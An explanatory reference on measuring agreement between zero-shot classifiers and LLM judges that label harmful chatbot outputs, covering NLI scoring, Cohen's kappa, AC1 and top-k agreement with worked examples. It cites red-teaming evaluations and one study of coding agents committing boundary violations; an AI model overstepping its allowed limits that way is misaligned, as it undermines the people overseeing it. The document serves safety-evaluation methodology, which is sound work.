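# Exact and top-k agreement between zero-shot classifiers and between LLM judges of harmful outputs

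## Zero-shot classifiers, LLM judges and the labels they give

Text classification assigns a piece of text one or more labels from a list, such as the topic of a news story, the mood of a review or the kind of harm in a chatbot's answer. Classifiers used to need thousands of labelled examples, but a zero-shot classifier can assign labels described in words without any training examples for those labels. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), prompted or fine-tuned to label or score another model's output. Safety researchers rely on LLM judges because they have far more outputs than they can read. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to see whether it will produce something harmful. LLM judges did some of the labelling in 35 of those papers, and human annotators did some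 in 13.

Two models that label the same text will sometimes disagree, and it matters how. Suppose a chatbot, on request, writes a text message in which a fake bank employee talks a pensioner into handing over a card and its PIN. Two models score the message against four harm categories:

| Harm category | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud or deception | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Violation of personal property | 0.37 | 0.48 |
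| Privacy violation | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Violence | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Model A labels the message as fraud, and model B labels it as violation of personal property. Exact agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label, so the message counts as a disagreement. Top-k agreement counts a match when one rater's first choice is among the other's k highest-ranked labels. Both models rank these two categories highest, so the message counts as a match at k = 2. The models also agree that the message is harmful.

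The scores are invented, but a real classifier has made this mistake. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) reports the errors of a guard model (a classifier that screens for unsafe content) on 3,900 examples with known harm categories. The model's second most common confusion was labelling fraud as violation of personal property, just behind labelling unfair content as toxic.

### How an NLI model ranks labels

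Many zero-shot classifiers rest on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues (2023), in *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference*, give the example of a premise about the EU betraying its partners in negotiations, which entails the hypothesis that the EU is not trustworthy. Large collections of such pairs exist, each marked as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and a model trained on them can score pairs it has never seen. Yin and colleagues proposed in 2019 to reuse these models as classifiers. The page for Facebook's *bart-large-mnli*, an early and still common model of this type, sets out the procedure:

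1. The text to classify becomes the premise.
2. A template turns each label into a hypothesis, so that "violence" becomes "This text is about violence."
3. The model reads the premise together with one hypothesis and outputs three raw scores, for entailment, neutral and contradiction. It repeats this for every label, which makes long label lists slow.
4. The software converts the raw scores into one score per label and sorts the labels. The label at the top is the classifier's answer.

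A full ranking therefore comes with every answer, whether or not anybody looks past the first line.

Step 4 uses either single-label or multi-label scoring. In single-label scoring, the score of label *i* is exp(*e*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*e*) over all the labels, where *e* is a label's raw entailment score. These scores add up to 1, so one label's score can rise only if others fall. In multi-label scoring, the score of label *i* is exp(*e*ᵢ) / (exp(*e*ᵢ) + exp(*c*ᵢ)), where *c* is a label's raw contradiction score. This score doesn't depend on the other labels, so several labels can score close to 1 on the same text, or none.

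Facebook shows both methods on the sentence "one day I will see the world". When the labels travel, cooking and dancing are scored against each other, travel gets 0.994, dancing 0.003 and cooking 0.003. When "exploration" is added and each label is scored alone, travel gets 0.995 and exploration 0.938, while the other two stay below 0.01. The single-label result shows why comparing rankings can mislead, since dancing ranks second with a score close to zero.

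The two versions can also rank the same labels differently, since only multi-label scoring uses the contradiction score. Suppose one label has *e* = 2 and *c* = 1, and another has *e* = 1.5 and *c* = −2. Single-label scoring ranks the first label higher, 0.62 to 0.38, while multi-label scoring ranks the second higher, 0.97 to 0.73. Hugging Face's software library, which many people use to run these models, has one setting for this choice and defaults to single-label scoring, so two teams could run the same model on the same texts and get different labels.

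Multi-label scoring also requires a threshold that a score must reach before the label applies. Chausson, Fourcade and colleagues (2025), in *The Insight-Inference Loop*, set a separate threshold for each statement they sought in tweets, after hand-labelling about 10 to 40 tweets for each. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, use 0.5 throughout. Their model is a small safety classifier that, unlike NLI classifiers, reads the text and all the labels in one pass. It treats safe versus unsafe as a single-label choice and its 14 harm categories as multi-label. When no category reaches 0.5, it chooses the one with the highest score.

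### How well NLI classifiers work

The broadest recent comparison is *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), which tested 38 models on 22 English datasets with no task-specific training. Its main measure is macro-F1. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model gives a label to texts it doesn't fit or misses texts it does fit. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The best NLI model reached 0.60 and *bart-large-mnli* 0.51. The best model overall, at 0.72, was a reranker. Search systems use rerankers to reorder results by relevance; here the text was the query and the label descriptions were the documents. The best LLM reached 0.67, but Aarab left out LLMs above 12 billion parameters, so the benchmark doesn't cover the large models that usually serve as judges.

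Size explains part of the reranker's lead, since it has 8 billion parameters and NLI models typically have about 300 million. A reranker of 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.61, barely ahead of the best NLI model. These scores are averages, and results vary widely by task. That NLI model scored 0.90 on sentiment, where nearly every dataset has two labels, and 0.42 on emotion, where the datasets have 6 and 32 labels. A harm taxonomy with a dozen overlapping categories is probably closer in difficulty to emotion than to sentiment.

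NLI classifiers remain in use because they need little compute and still perform respectably. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorted 900 Reddit comments by whether they expressed belief in a false claim, corrected it or did neither. It calls BART-MNLI a strong baseline beside much larger LLMs. The best of those LLMs reached a macro-F1 of only 0.50, while a small model fine-tuned on labelled comments reached 0.62.

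Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021) argued in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification* that these models rely more on surface word patterns than on meaning. When they randomly shuffled the words of each input, a model trained on a standard NLI dataset lost 6.4 points of accuracy on film-review sentiment and none on two topic datasets. It also gave 85% of the news stories the same label as before. Word order matters a good deal for telling a threat from a report of a threat, though perhaps little for telling sport from business.

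They also trained the same model five times with different settings and random seeds, keeping only versions that did about equally well on NLI (90.0% to 90.8%). On a ten-topic dataset of questions and answers, the five versions ranged from 26.9% to 50.2% accuracy. If each text has one correct label, the best and worst versions must have given different labels to at least 23% of the texts, because one was right that much more often. So two NLI classifiers can have the same design, the same training set and similar NLI accuracy, and still disagree on many texts.

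Laurer and colleagues later added 28 ordinary classification datasets to the NLI training data, which improved performance on unseen tasks by 9.4% on average. This addresses the complaint about poor results better than the one about word patterns, since a classifier could score higher on average and still rely on word patterns.

### What an LLM judge takes in and gives back

An LLM judge usually receives the request, the response and a rubric that explains what counts as harmful and how to answer. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six LLMs a request with its response and asked six yes-or-no questions, including whether the response was safe, whether it was a refusal and whether it contained warnings. The LLMs gave a one-line reason for each answer.

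Classifying a response without the request is a different task from classifying the two together. OpenAI's moderation classifier scores the response alone, and Wan and colleagues found that it flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The criteria matter as much. In the same study, Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged the story for violence, while a third classifier and a GPT-4o judge with written criteria treated it as parody rather than misinformation. Unlike the disagreement over the bank message, this one is about whether the story is harmful at all, so counting near matches between categories would not resolve it.

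The form of a judge's output limits which kinds of agreement are measurable. The simplest form is a verdict, a final yes-or-no label such as safe or unsafe. Ranking isn't useful with only two labels, because the top two are always the same.

Other judges return a severity score, from 1 to 5 in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) and from 0 to 10 for one of the judges that Wan and colleagues tested. Researchers then count an output as harmful if its score is at or above a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can change the result considerably. On one set of 1-to-5 scores, Wan and colleagues found 4.6% of responses harmful with a cut-off of 3 and 1.3% with a cut-off of 5. Severity scores rank responses from mild to severe but don't rank the harm categories within a response, so a near match between two severity judges means that their scores are close.

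Classifiers and LLM judges may give a single harm category, a partial ranking of categories or a complete one. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes guard models that sort a text into safe, controversial or unsafe and may attach one category, such as violent crime, with no second choice. The classifier in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) prints "unsafe" followed by category codes with their scores in descending order. It drops every category below its threshold, so the ranking is partial and its length varies from text to text. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) gets a complete ranking by prompting LLMs to write a score between 0 and 1 for every type of harm. Researchers with access to a model's internal probabilities can also offer the labels as a multiple-choice question and compare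 the probabilities of the possible answers, as Aarab did. This ranks the labels even when the LLM would otherwise name only one.

In *DialogGuard*, Luo and Laban (2025) tested a zero-shot classifier and LLM judges on the same chatbot responses and compared the results with human labels. They used 200 risky and 200 safe responses for each of five harms. The classifier, an NLI model called *bart-large-mnli*, matched the human labels on 59.5% to 80.5% of responses, depending on the harm. Three LLMs, each judging alone, matched them on 67.5% to 89.0%. On insults, *bart-large-mnli* was more accurate than all three LLMs.

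The NLI model did worst on mental manipulation, where it caught 98% of the manipulative responses, but nearly half of the responses it flagged were safe. Its scores were much better than its labels, because the cut-off discarded much of the information in the scores. Given one manipulative and one safe response at random, it scored the manipulative one higher about 92% of the time, compared with 78% to 83% for the LLM judges. The LLM judges' scale had only three levels, so ties lowered their figures.

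### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers use a second judge for a few reasons. One is to show that a headline result does not depend on the choice of judge. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) had a second model re-judge all 15,822 of its responses for this reason. Another is the suspicion that a judge is too lenient toward models from its own company. *Before Retrieval Begins* used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so it had Anthropic's Claude re-judge 125 of the responses. A third is the lack of human labels. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) re-scored 250 responses with another company's model "to bound judge error without a human anchor".

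Comparing two judges gives only a lower bound on their errors. The two judges agreed on whether a response was unsafe in 238 of the 250 cases. If every response has one right verdict, exactly one judge was wrong in each of the other 12 cases, so they made at least 12 errors between them. Both judges could be right on all of the 238 or wrong on many of them, and checking this requires evidence from outside the pair. The same paper provides some, from a person who labeled 185 responses without seeing the judge's answers.

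LLM judges can agree closely with each other without being accurate. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), LLMs compared replies to hate speech. On coherence, one LLM's agreement with another reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.764, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, but its kappa with human experts was only 0.214. *SecRespond* (2026) averages the scores of three judges from three developers and notes that the average is reliable only if the judges are consistent and do not share a bias. Of these two conditions, the judges' scores alone can test only consistency.

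Accuracy also has a weakness, because it is always measured against some reference. Wan and colleagues compared eight automated evaluators with human labels and found kappas from 0.21 to 0.81, but the labels came from one annotator applying one written criterion, and the paper declines to call those labels ground truth.

Whether two judges can replace each other depends on the decision they are used for. All eight evaluators in that study rated the same one of two attacks as stronger, by a wide margin. But under the weaker attack, the HarmBench classifier gave a higher success rate for Llama-2 than for Llama-3 (4.4% versus 1.9%, a gap that was not significant after statistical correction), while OpenAI's moderation classifier gave a higher rate for Llama-3 (7.7% versus 3.5%). The human labels showed almost no difference between the models. Swapping one classifier for the other therefore leaves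 the ranking of the attacks unchanged but reverses the ranking of the models.

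## Exact agreement and Cohen's kappa

When most outputs are harmless, two judges can agree on nearly all of them just by answering "safe" nearly every time. Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for this. Suppose two judges read the same 1,000 responses. Each flags 50 as unsafe, but only 20 of those are the same responses:

| | Judge B: unsafe | Judge B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: unsafe** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
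| **Judge A: safe** | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judges gave the same verdict on 940 of the 1,000 responses (both flagged 20 and both passed 920), so their exact agreement is 94%. But judge B passed 30 of the 50 responses that judge A flagged.

### How kappa works

Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, proposed comparing exact agreement with expected agreement, which is the agreement two raters would reach if each kept its own label frequencies but chose independently of the other. For these two judges the calculation runs as follows:

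1. Each judge flags 5% of the responses. If they chose independently, both would flag the same response 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time.
2. Both would pass the same response 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time.
3. Expected agreement is the sum of the two, 90.5%.
4. Exact agreement is 3.5 points above that. The most it could have been is 9.5 points above.
5. Kappa is 3.5 / 9.5, or 0.37.

Kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), where "observed" is the rate of exact agreement and "expected" is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when the two rates are equal and negative when the raters agree less often than expected. With more than two labels, expected agreement is still a sum of products, one for each label.

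*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives a formula that makes kappa easier to interpret when both judges flag equally often. Judge B flagged 40% of the responses that judge A flagged (20 of 50) and 3.2% of the responses that judge A passed (30 of 950). Kappa is the difference, 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.37, which measures how much more likely judge B is to flag a response that judge A flagged than one that judge A passed.

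### Why rare harms lower kappa

If each judge flags 500 responses instead of 50 and they still disagree on 60, they share 470 flags and 470 passes, so exact agreement is still 94%. Expected agreement falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, and kappa rises to 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88.

*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) made this problem well known as one of two paradoxes. Raters can agree on almost everything and still have a low kappa when one label is much more common than the other. The second paradox is that, for the same exact agreement, kappa can be higher when the raters use the labels at different rates. Suppose judge A flags 80 of the 1,000 responses and judge B flags only 20, all of them among judge A's 80. They still disagree on 60, but kappa rises slightly, from 0.37 to 0.38, even though judge A reports a harm rate of 8% and judge B reports 2%.

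Critics regard the dependence on prevalence as a flaw, since kappa can change even when the judges don't. Suppose two judges each catch 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 3% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If half of the responses are harmful, their exact agreement is 88% and their kappa is 0.76. If only 1% are harmful, exact agreement rises to 94% and kappa falls to 0.20. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) distinguishes correcting for chance from being unaffected by prevalence. Kappa corrects fully for chance, since a classifier that guesses at random always gets about 0, but it still varies with prevalence. So a kappa from a set of successful attacks isn't comparable with a kappa from ordinary conversations, even for the same two judges.

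The idea of expected agreement is also disputed. The statistician Kilem Gwet argues in *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* that multiplying the label frequencies gives a probability of agreement only if the two sets of ratings are independent. Competent raters are not independent, because both respond to the same text. Most of the 920 responses that both judges passed were presumably easy enough that neither judge had to guess, yet the number of joint passes expected by chance is 902.5.

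Artstein and Poesio defend low kappas on rare classes. They write that reliability "implies the ability to distinguish between categories", and when one category is very common, raters can often agree and be right without distinguishing between the categories. On this view, expected agreement is the agreement the judges would reach if one judge's verdict carried no information about the other's. It is a baseline, not a description of how they reached their verdicts. In the example with 1% harmful responses, each judge flags about 39 responses in 1,000, and about 30 of those are false alarms. The low kappa is correct because a flag from one judge is weak evidence that the other will flag the same response.

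The jump from 0.37 to 0.88 is also weaker evidence against kappa than it looks, because judges who share 470 of 500 flags agree much better about harm than judges who share 20 of 50. A fairer test would keep the original judges' behaviour, with judge B flagging 40% of the responses judge A flags and 3.2% of those it passes, but use a sample in which judge A flags half of the responses. Exact agreement would then fall to 68%, and kappa would stay at 0.37.

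The defence is more persuasive for safety work, because the rare class is usually the one that matters. The 920 joint passes show that both judges can recognise an ordinary safe answer, but all the evidence about whether they agree on harm comes from the 80 responses that at least one of them flagged. With so few responses, five more shared flags would raise kappa from 0.37 to 0.47, so a kappa for a rare harm needs a confidence interval.

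Calling a low kappa a paradox can also excuse a bad judge. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), LLM judges and people labelled boundary violations by coding agents. Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with the human labels on one kind of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the prevalence paradox. Rarity explains how exact agreement could be high despite a low kappa, but not why kappa is negative. With yes-or-no labels, kappa is negative only if the judge flagged a smaller share of the cases people marked as violations than of the cases they cleared.

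### Alternatives to kappa

Gwet's remedy is a coefficient called AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports Gwet's reasoning, which is that expected agreement should never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's can be anywhere from 0 to 1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the formula for AC1's expected agreement, which for two labels is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of responses that the two judges flag. In the original example *p* is 0.05, so expected agreement is 0.095 and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.93.

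AC1's formula for expected agreement makes sense if raters guess only on hard items. It multiplies ½, the chance that a coin-flip guess matches the other rater's label, by 4*p*(1 − *p*), a rough estimate of the share of items on which somebody guessed. This estimate is 100% when the judges flag half of the responses and 19% when they flag 5%. When both judges flag equally often, AC1's expected agreement is 1 minus kappa's, so AC1 subtracts less as harm gets rarer, while kappa subtracts more. If both flag 5% of responses, expected agreement is 9.5% under AC1 and 90.5% under kappa.

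However, a judge with a low flag rate could still be guessing. Suppose two judges each flag 50 of the 1,000 responses at random. On average, they share 2.5 flags and agree on 90.5% of the responses. Their kappa is 0, but their AC1 is 0.90, close to the 0.93 of the judges who shared 20 flags.

With two labels, prevalence-adjusted kappa sets expected agreement at 50% whatever the label frequencies, so it is just exact agreement on a different scale: 2 × observed agreement − 1. It is 0.88 for the original judges.

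A more useful remedy is to report agreement separately for each class. For the harmful class, this is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both judges, or 40 / 100 = 40%. For the safe class it is 1,840 / 1,900 = 97%. The measures compare as follows:

| | Original judges | Judges who flag half | Random judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from each judge | 50 | 500 | 50 |
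| Flags in common | 20 | 470 | 2.5 |
| Exact agreement | 94% | 94% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Agreement on the harmful class | 40% | 94% | 5% |
| Agreement on the safe class | 97% | 94% | 95% |

Opitz recommends reporting more than one number. For two judges with yes-or-no verdicts, the simplest way is to print the two-by-two table, since a reader can calculate every measure above from its four counts.

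### Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha

Scott's pi (1955) has the same form as kappa but pools the two raters' labels before calculating expected agreement. If both judges flag 5% of outputs, pi and kappa are equal. If judge A flags 8% and judge B flags 2%, with observed agreement unchanged, the pooled rate is still 5%, so pi stays at 0.37 while kappa rises to 0.38. Pi therefore avoids the paradox in which kappa rises as the raters' label rates diverge. Pi is never higher than kappa, and Artstein and Poesio find that the difference is usually small in practice.

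They recommend pi for judging whether other raters with the same instructions would reproduce the labels, because it counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. They recommend kappa for judging how far to trust the labels on which these two raters agree. In their example, an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst seldom agree, but when both recommend buying, the advice deserves more confidence than the same advice from two like-minded analysts.

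Neither coefficient shows that judge A flags outputs as harmful four times as often as judge B, so swapping one judge for the other requires comparing their flag rates directly.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). It pools labels as pi does, with a small correction for sample size, and for the original judges the two differ only in the fourth decimal place (0.3687 and 0.3684). Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing labels, and, like weighted kappa, it can count some disagreements as worse than others.

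Alpha also varies with prevalence. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado, 2026), three LLMs each sorted 1,126 arguments by type three times. Alpha was 0.75 for mathematical proofs, which used several types, and 0.55 for legal arguments, 84% of which fell into one type. Raw agreement was higher on the legal and everyday arguments than on the proofs, and the paper warns that alpha alone would make those two genres look less reliable than they are. But the defence of kappa also applies here. The LLMs clearly agreed that most legal arguments were of the common type, but this is little evidence that they could agree on the others.

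### What counts as a good kappa

Many papers interpret kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these bands were arbitrary. By this scale, two judges who disagree on 60 of 1,000 responses have "fair" agreement if each flags 50 responses and "almost perfect" agreement if each flags 500.

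Conventions differ between fields, and Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level of agreement as "little more than a black art". Researchers who code texts have often followed Krippendorff in requiring 0.8 and accepting 0.67 to 0.8 only for tentative conclusions. Krippendorff later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". By his thresholds, a value of 0.65 is unacceptable, although Landis and Koch's scale labels it substantial.

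The bands are even less suitable for AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to it, because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable. The comparison of kappa and AC1 mentioned above still applies them. For the same diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder by one pair of clinicians, it reports a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). The two random judges' AC1 of 0.90 would count as "almost perfect" agreement.

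### Kappa in recent studies of LLM judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. It compared each judge with human labels, not with other judges, so its "exact match" is closer to accuracy than to agreement between judges. On MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers or declares a tie, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its exact match. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had an exact match of 85% and a kappa of 0.48.

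Chance agreement can explain only a small part of the gap between exact match and kappa, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. By the kappa formula, the gap equals (1 − observed) × expected / (1 − expected). The paper puts expected agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, so an exact match of 85% would produce a gap of 7.5 points and a kappa of about 0.78. More likely, the gap arises because the two figures cover different items. Exact match leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so picking a winner in those cases would lower a judge's kappa but not its exact match.

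The results on RewardBench support this explanation. That benchmark has two labels and no ties, and the researchers randomised the order of the answers, so expected agreement is about one half. Chance alone would then produce an average gap of about 9 points, and the reported average is about 10.

Human raters show the MT-Bench gap too. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that they agreed with each other 82.7% of the time on that benchmark, but with an alpha of only 0.478. Norman and colleagues' advice to report kappa beside exact match is sound, as long as both cover the same items. But the 34 to 41 points they report don't measure how much chance inflates agreement.

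They also found that a judge's rank depends heavily on the benchmark. The 21 judges' kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify the objectively correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and near the bottom on JudgeBench. High self-consistency did not guarantee quality. Qwen 3 8B repeated its own MT-Bench verdicts almost perfectly (alpha 0.99), but it changed its verdict on 19% of the comparisons when the two answers swapped places.

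*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) measures agreement between LLM judges on whether AI agents used software tools correctly. Pairs of judges agreed on 79.1% of verdicts when given the correct answer, with an average kappa of 0.42. Without the answer, they agreed on 92.6%, with an average kappa of 0.56. The paper attributes the increase to the prompt, which made the verdicts less varied, rather than to genuine consensus. If that is right, correcting for chance didn't remove the prompt's effect, since kappa rose too.

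Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, compared two LLM judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, on about 24,000 responses from four models. The prompts asked the models to deflect a claim with a fallacy, such as attacking the opponent or changing the subject. Both judges answered eight yes-or-no questions about each response, and there were no human labels. These are the results for four of the questions:

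| Does the response ... | Share of "yes" | Exact agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuse? | 25% | 98.9% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| contain any fallacy? | 74% | 97.8% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| change the subject (a red herring)? | 39% | 84.5% | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| comply, but with disclaimers that undercut it (a soft refusal)? | 5% | 94.7% | 0.45 | 0.94 |

Kappa and AC1 are nearly equal except on soft refusals. The judges agreed better on soft refusals than on red herrings according to AC1, but worse according to kappa. The soft refusals closely resemble the hypothetical example of two judges who each flag 5% of responses. The published figures imply that agreement on the "yes" class was only about 50%.

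Kanke also reported agreement on whether a response contained any fallacy separately for each model. On outputs from Claude Opus 4.7, about half of which contained a fallacy, the two judges had a kappa of 0.91. On outputs from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, kappa was 0.32 and 0.28, though AC1 exceeded 0.95 for both. The judges and rubric were the same throughout, but DeepSeek and Grok produced a fallacy more than 99% of the time, so responses without one were the rare class. By Kanke's figures, DeepSeek gave only about 24 such responses and Grok about 6, out of roughly 6,000 each.

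The judges agree that both models almost always comply, which explains the high AC1 and is enough for reporting a compliance rate. Because kappa is low, it is uncertain whether the judges could pick out the few responses that don't comply, and a researcher studying those exceptions would need to read them. Kanke treats the finer categories, including soft refusals, as provisional until people have checked the labels.

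## Top-k agreement and how much of it arises by chance

Cohen's kappa treats all disagreements equally. When one judge labels a message as fraud, a second judge who labels it as violation of personal property gets no more credit than one who labels it as violence. Relaxed agreement measures count near matches as agreement, so they give credit for the closer answer. But judges who choose at random also produce near matches, usually far more than exact matches, so a relaxed agreement figure means little without the level expected by chance.

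### What "top-3 agreement" can mean

Top-k agreement is the share of items on which one rater's first choice is among the other's k highest-ranked labels. It can change when the raters swap roles, because judge A's first choice may be judge B's second while B's first choice is A's fifth. Top-k overlap is the share of items on which the two raters' k highest-ranked labels have at least one label in common. Swapping the raters does not change it, and it is never lower than top-k agreement, because A's first choice is one of A's top k. At k = 1 both measures equal exact agreement.

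Medical studies use both. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, one of a specialist dermatologist's three diagnoses matched the single reference label 38% of the time ("top-3" accuracy), and the first choice alone matched 27% of the time. *Reliability and Accuracy of Inpatient Teledermatology in Asian Patients* (Chung, Lau and colleagues, 2025) measured overlap, counting a match if two doctors' lists of possible diagnoses shared any entry. *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks*, a review of AI diagnosis, covers studies of both kinds.

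Other papers give partial credit. *TopoQuant* (2026) studies which words a language model attends to before and after compression. Its "top-3 attention agreement" is the number of words two top-3 lists share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) divides the number of shared entries by k instead, and has a stricter version that counts only entries in the same position in both lists. Two top-3 lists that share only one label count as a full match under top-3 overlap, but score 0.33 when the shared entries are divided by k and 0.20 under *TopoQuant*'s measure.

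The same data can give different agreement rates depending on how agreement is defined. *Who Gets Named* (2026) asked four language models questions that led them to name people, and found 31 cases in which at least two models named somebody on the paper's list. The models named identical sets of people in 29.0% of those cases, all their sets shared at least one person in 45.2%, and at least two models' sets overlapped in 51.6%.

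### Chance levels when labels are equally common

Suppose there are m labels and both judges rank them at random.

- **Exact agreement** is 1/m, since B's first choice is equally likely to be any of the m labels.
- **Top-k agreement** is k/m, since B's top k contains k of the m labels that A might have put first.
- **Top-k overlap** is 1 − C(m−k, k) / C(m, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels from m. The lists miss each other only if B takes all k labels from the m − k that A left out.

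With 10 labels and k = 3, judge B can choose three labels in 120 ways, and 35 of those include none of judge A's three. The other 85 include at least one, so the two lists would overlap by chance 71% of the time.

Now suppose two real judges reach 40% exact agreement, 75% top-3 agreement and 85% top-3 overlap on those 10 labels. The correction is the same as for kappa, the excess over expected agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

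| Measure | Observed | Expected by chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 40% | 10% | 0.33 |
| Top-3 agreement | 75% | 30% | 0.64 |
| Top-3 overlap | 85% | 71% | 0.49 |

The highest raw figure is therefore not the strongest evidence of agreement. Out of 100 items, the judges' first choices differ on 60. On 35 of those 60 (58%), A's first choice is B's second or third. If B had ranked the other nine labels at random, that would happen only 22% of the time (two places out of nine), so these near misses are evidence of agreement beyond the exact matches. On the remaining 25 items, A's first choice is outside B's top three, and their top-three lists overlap on 10 (40%). Filling the rest of A's list at random would produce an overlap on 58% of the 25, so the rise from 75% to 85% is smaller than chance alone would produce.

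The chance level of top-k overlap also rises quickly with k. With 10 labels, it is 38% at k = 2 and 93% at k = 4, and from k = 6 any two lists must share a label. Chance levels are higher with fewer labels. The bank message at the start of this reference had four harm categories, so random judges would reach 50% top-2 agreement and 83% top-2 overlap. With GLiGuard's 14 categories and k = 3, chance agreement is 21% and chance overlap is 55%.

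High chance agreement also narrows the range of scores. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024) notes that scores not corrected for chance tend to cluster together, which makes it hard to tell systems apart. In the ten-label example, every pair of judges that does at least as well as chance scores between 71% and 100% on top-3 overlap.

The same effect appears in real data from the two dermatologists in Chung and colleagues' study. Their preferred diagnoses matched for 80% of 190 patients, with a kappa of 0.75. Counting any match between their lists raised agreement to 97.4%, but kappa only to 0.76. By the usual formula, this implies that about 89% agreement would be expected by chance for the lists, compared with 20% for the preferred diagnoses. The paper gives no formula for applying kappa to lists, so the 89% is only a rough guide. It is far above the 42% that two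 random lists of three would reach if the study's 19 diagnostic categories were equally common. One likely reason is that some skin conditions are much more common than others.

### Unequal label use and the shuffling test

When judges favour some labels, expected top-k agreement is a sum over all the labels:

(share of items where A ranks the label first) × (share of items where the label is in B's top k)

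B's shares add up to k instead of 1 because B picks k labels for each item. If either judge uses all m labels equally often, the sum is again k/m, so the simple formula fails only when both judges use labels unevenly.

Judges of harmful outputs normally favor the same labels, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that judge A ranks fraud first on 60% of the items and each of the other nine labels equally often, and that judge B has fraud in its top three on 90% of the items and each of the others equally often. Fraud contributes 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% to the expected top-3 agreement, and the other nine labels contribute 0.40 × 0.233, or about 9%. The total is 63%, compared with 30% if both judges used all ten labels equally often, and the chance-corrected value of the observed 75% falls from 0.64 to 0.32.

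Top-k overlap is harder to correct for chance because it also depends on which labels a judge tends to list together. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) is a collection of web documents that LLMs sorted by topic, quality and other properties. Its annotators give one or two labels per property, and any shared label counts as agreement. To calculate the agreement expected by chance, the paper assumes that an annotator draws the second label from the same frequencies as the first, excluding the label already used.

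Correcting for chance made a large difference. On a property that records debris such as leftover web code, a small model agreed with the reference LLMs on 79% of documents, but expected agreement by chance was 71%, so kappa was only 0.27. On education level, the same small model had higher raw agreement than a larger one (98% versus 96%) but a lower kappa (0.79 versus 0.88). The paper suggests that raw and expected agreement may be this high because the set of labels is unbalanced or because the agreement score is "too relaxed".

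A shuffling test avoids the assumption about second labels:

1. Calculate the agreement between the two judges as usual.
2. Leave judge A's rankings where they are, and deal judge B's rankings out to the items at random. Keep each ranking whole.
3. Calculate the agreement again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about a thousand times.

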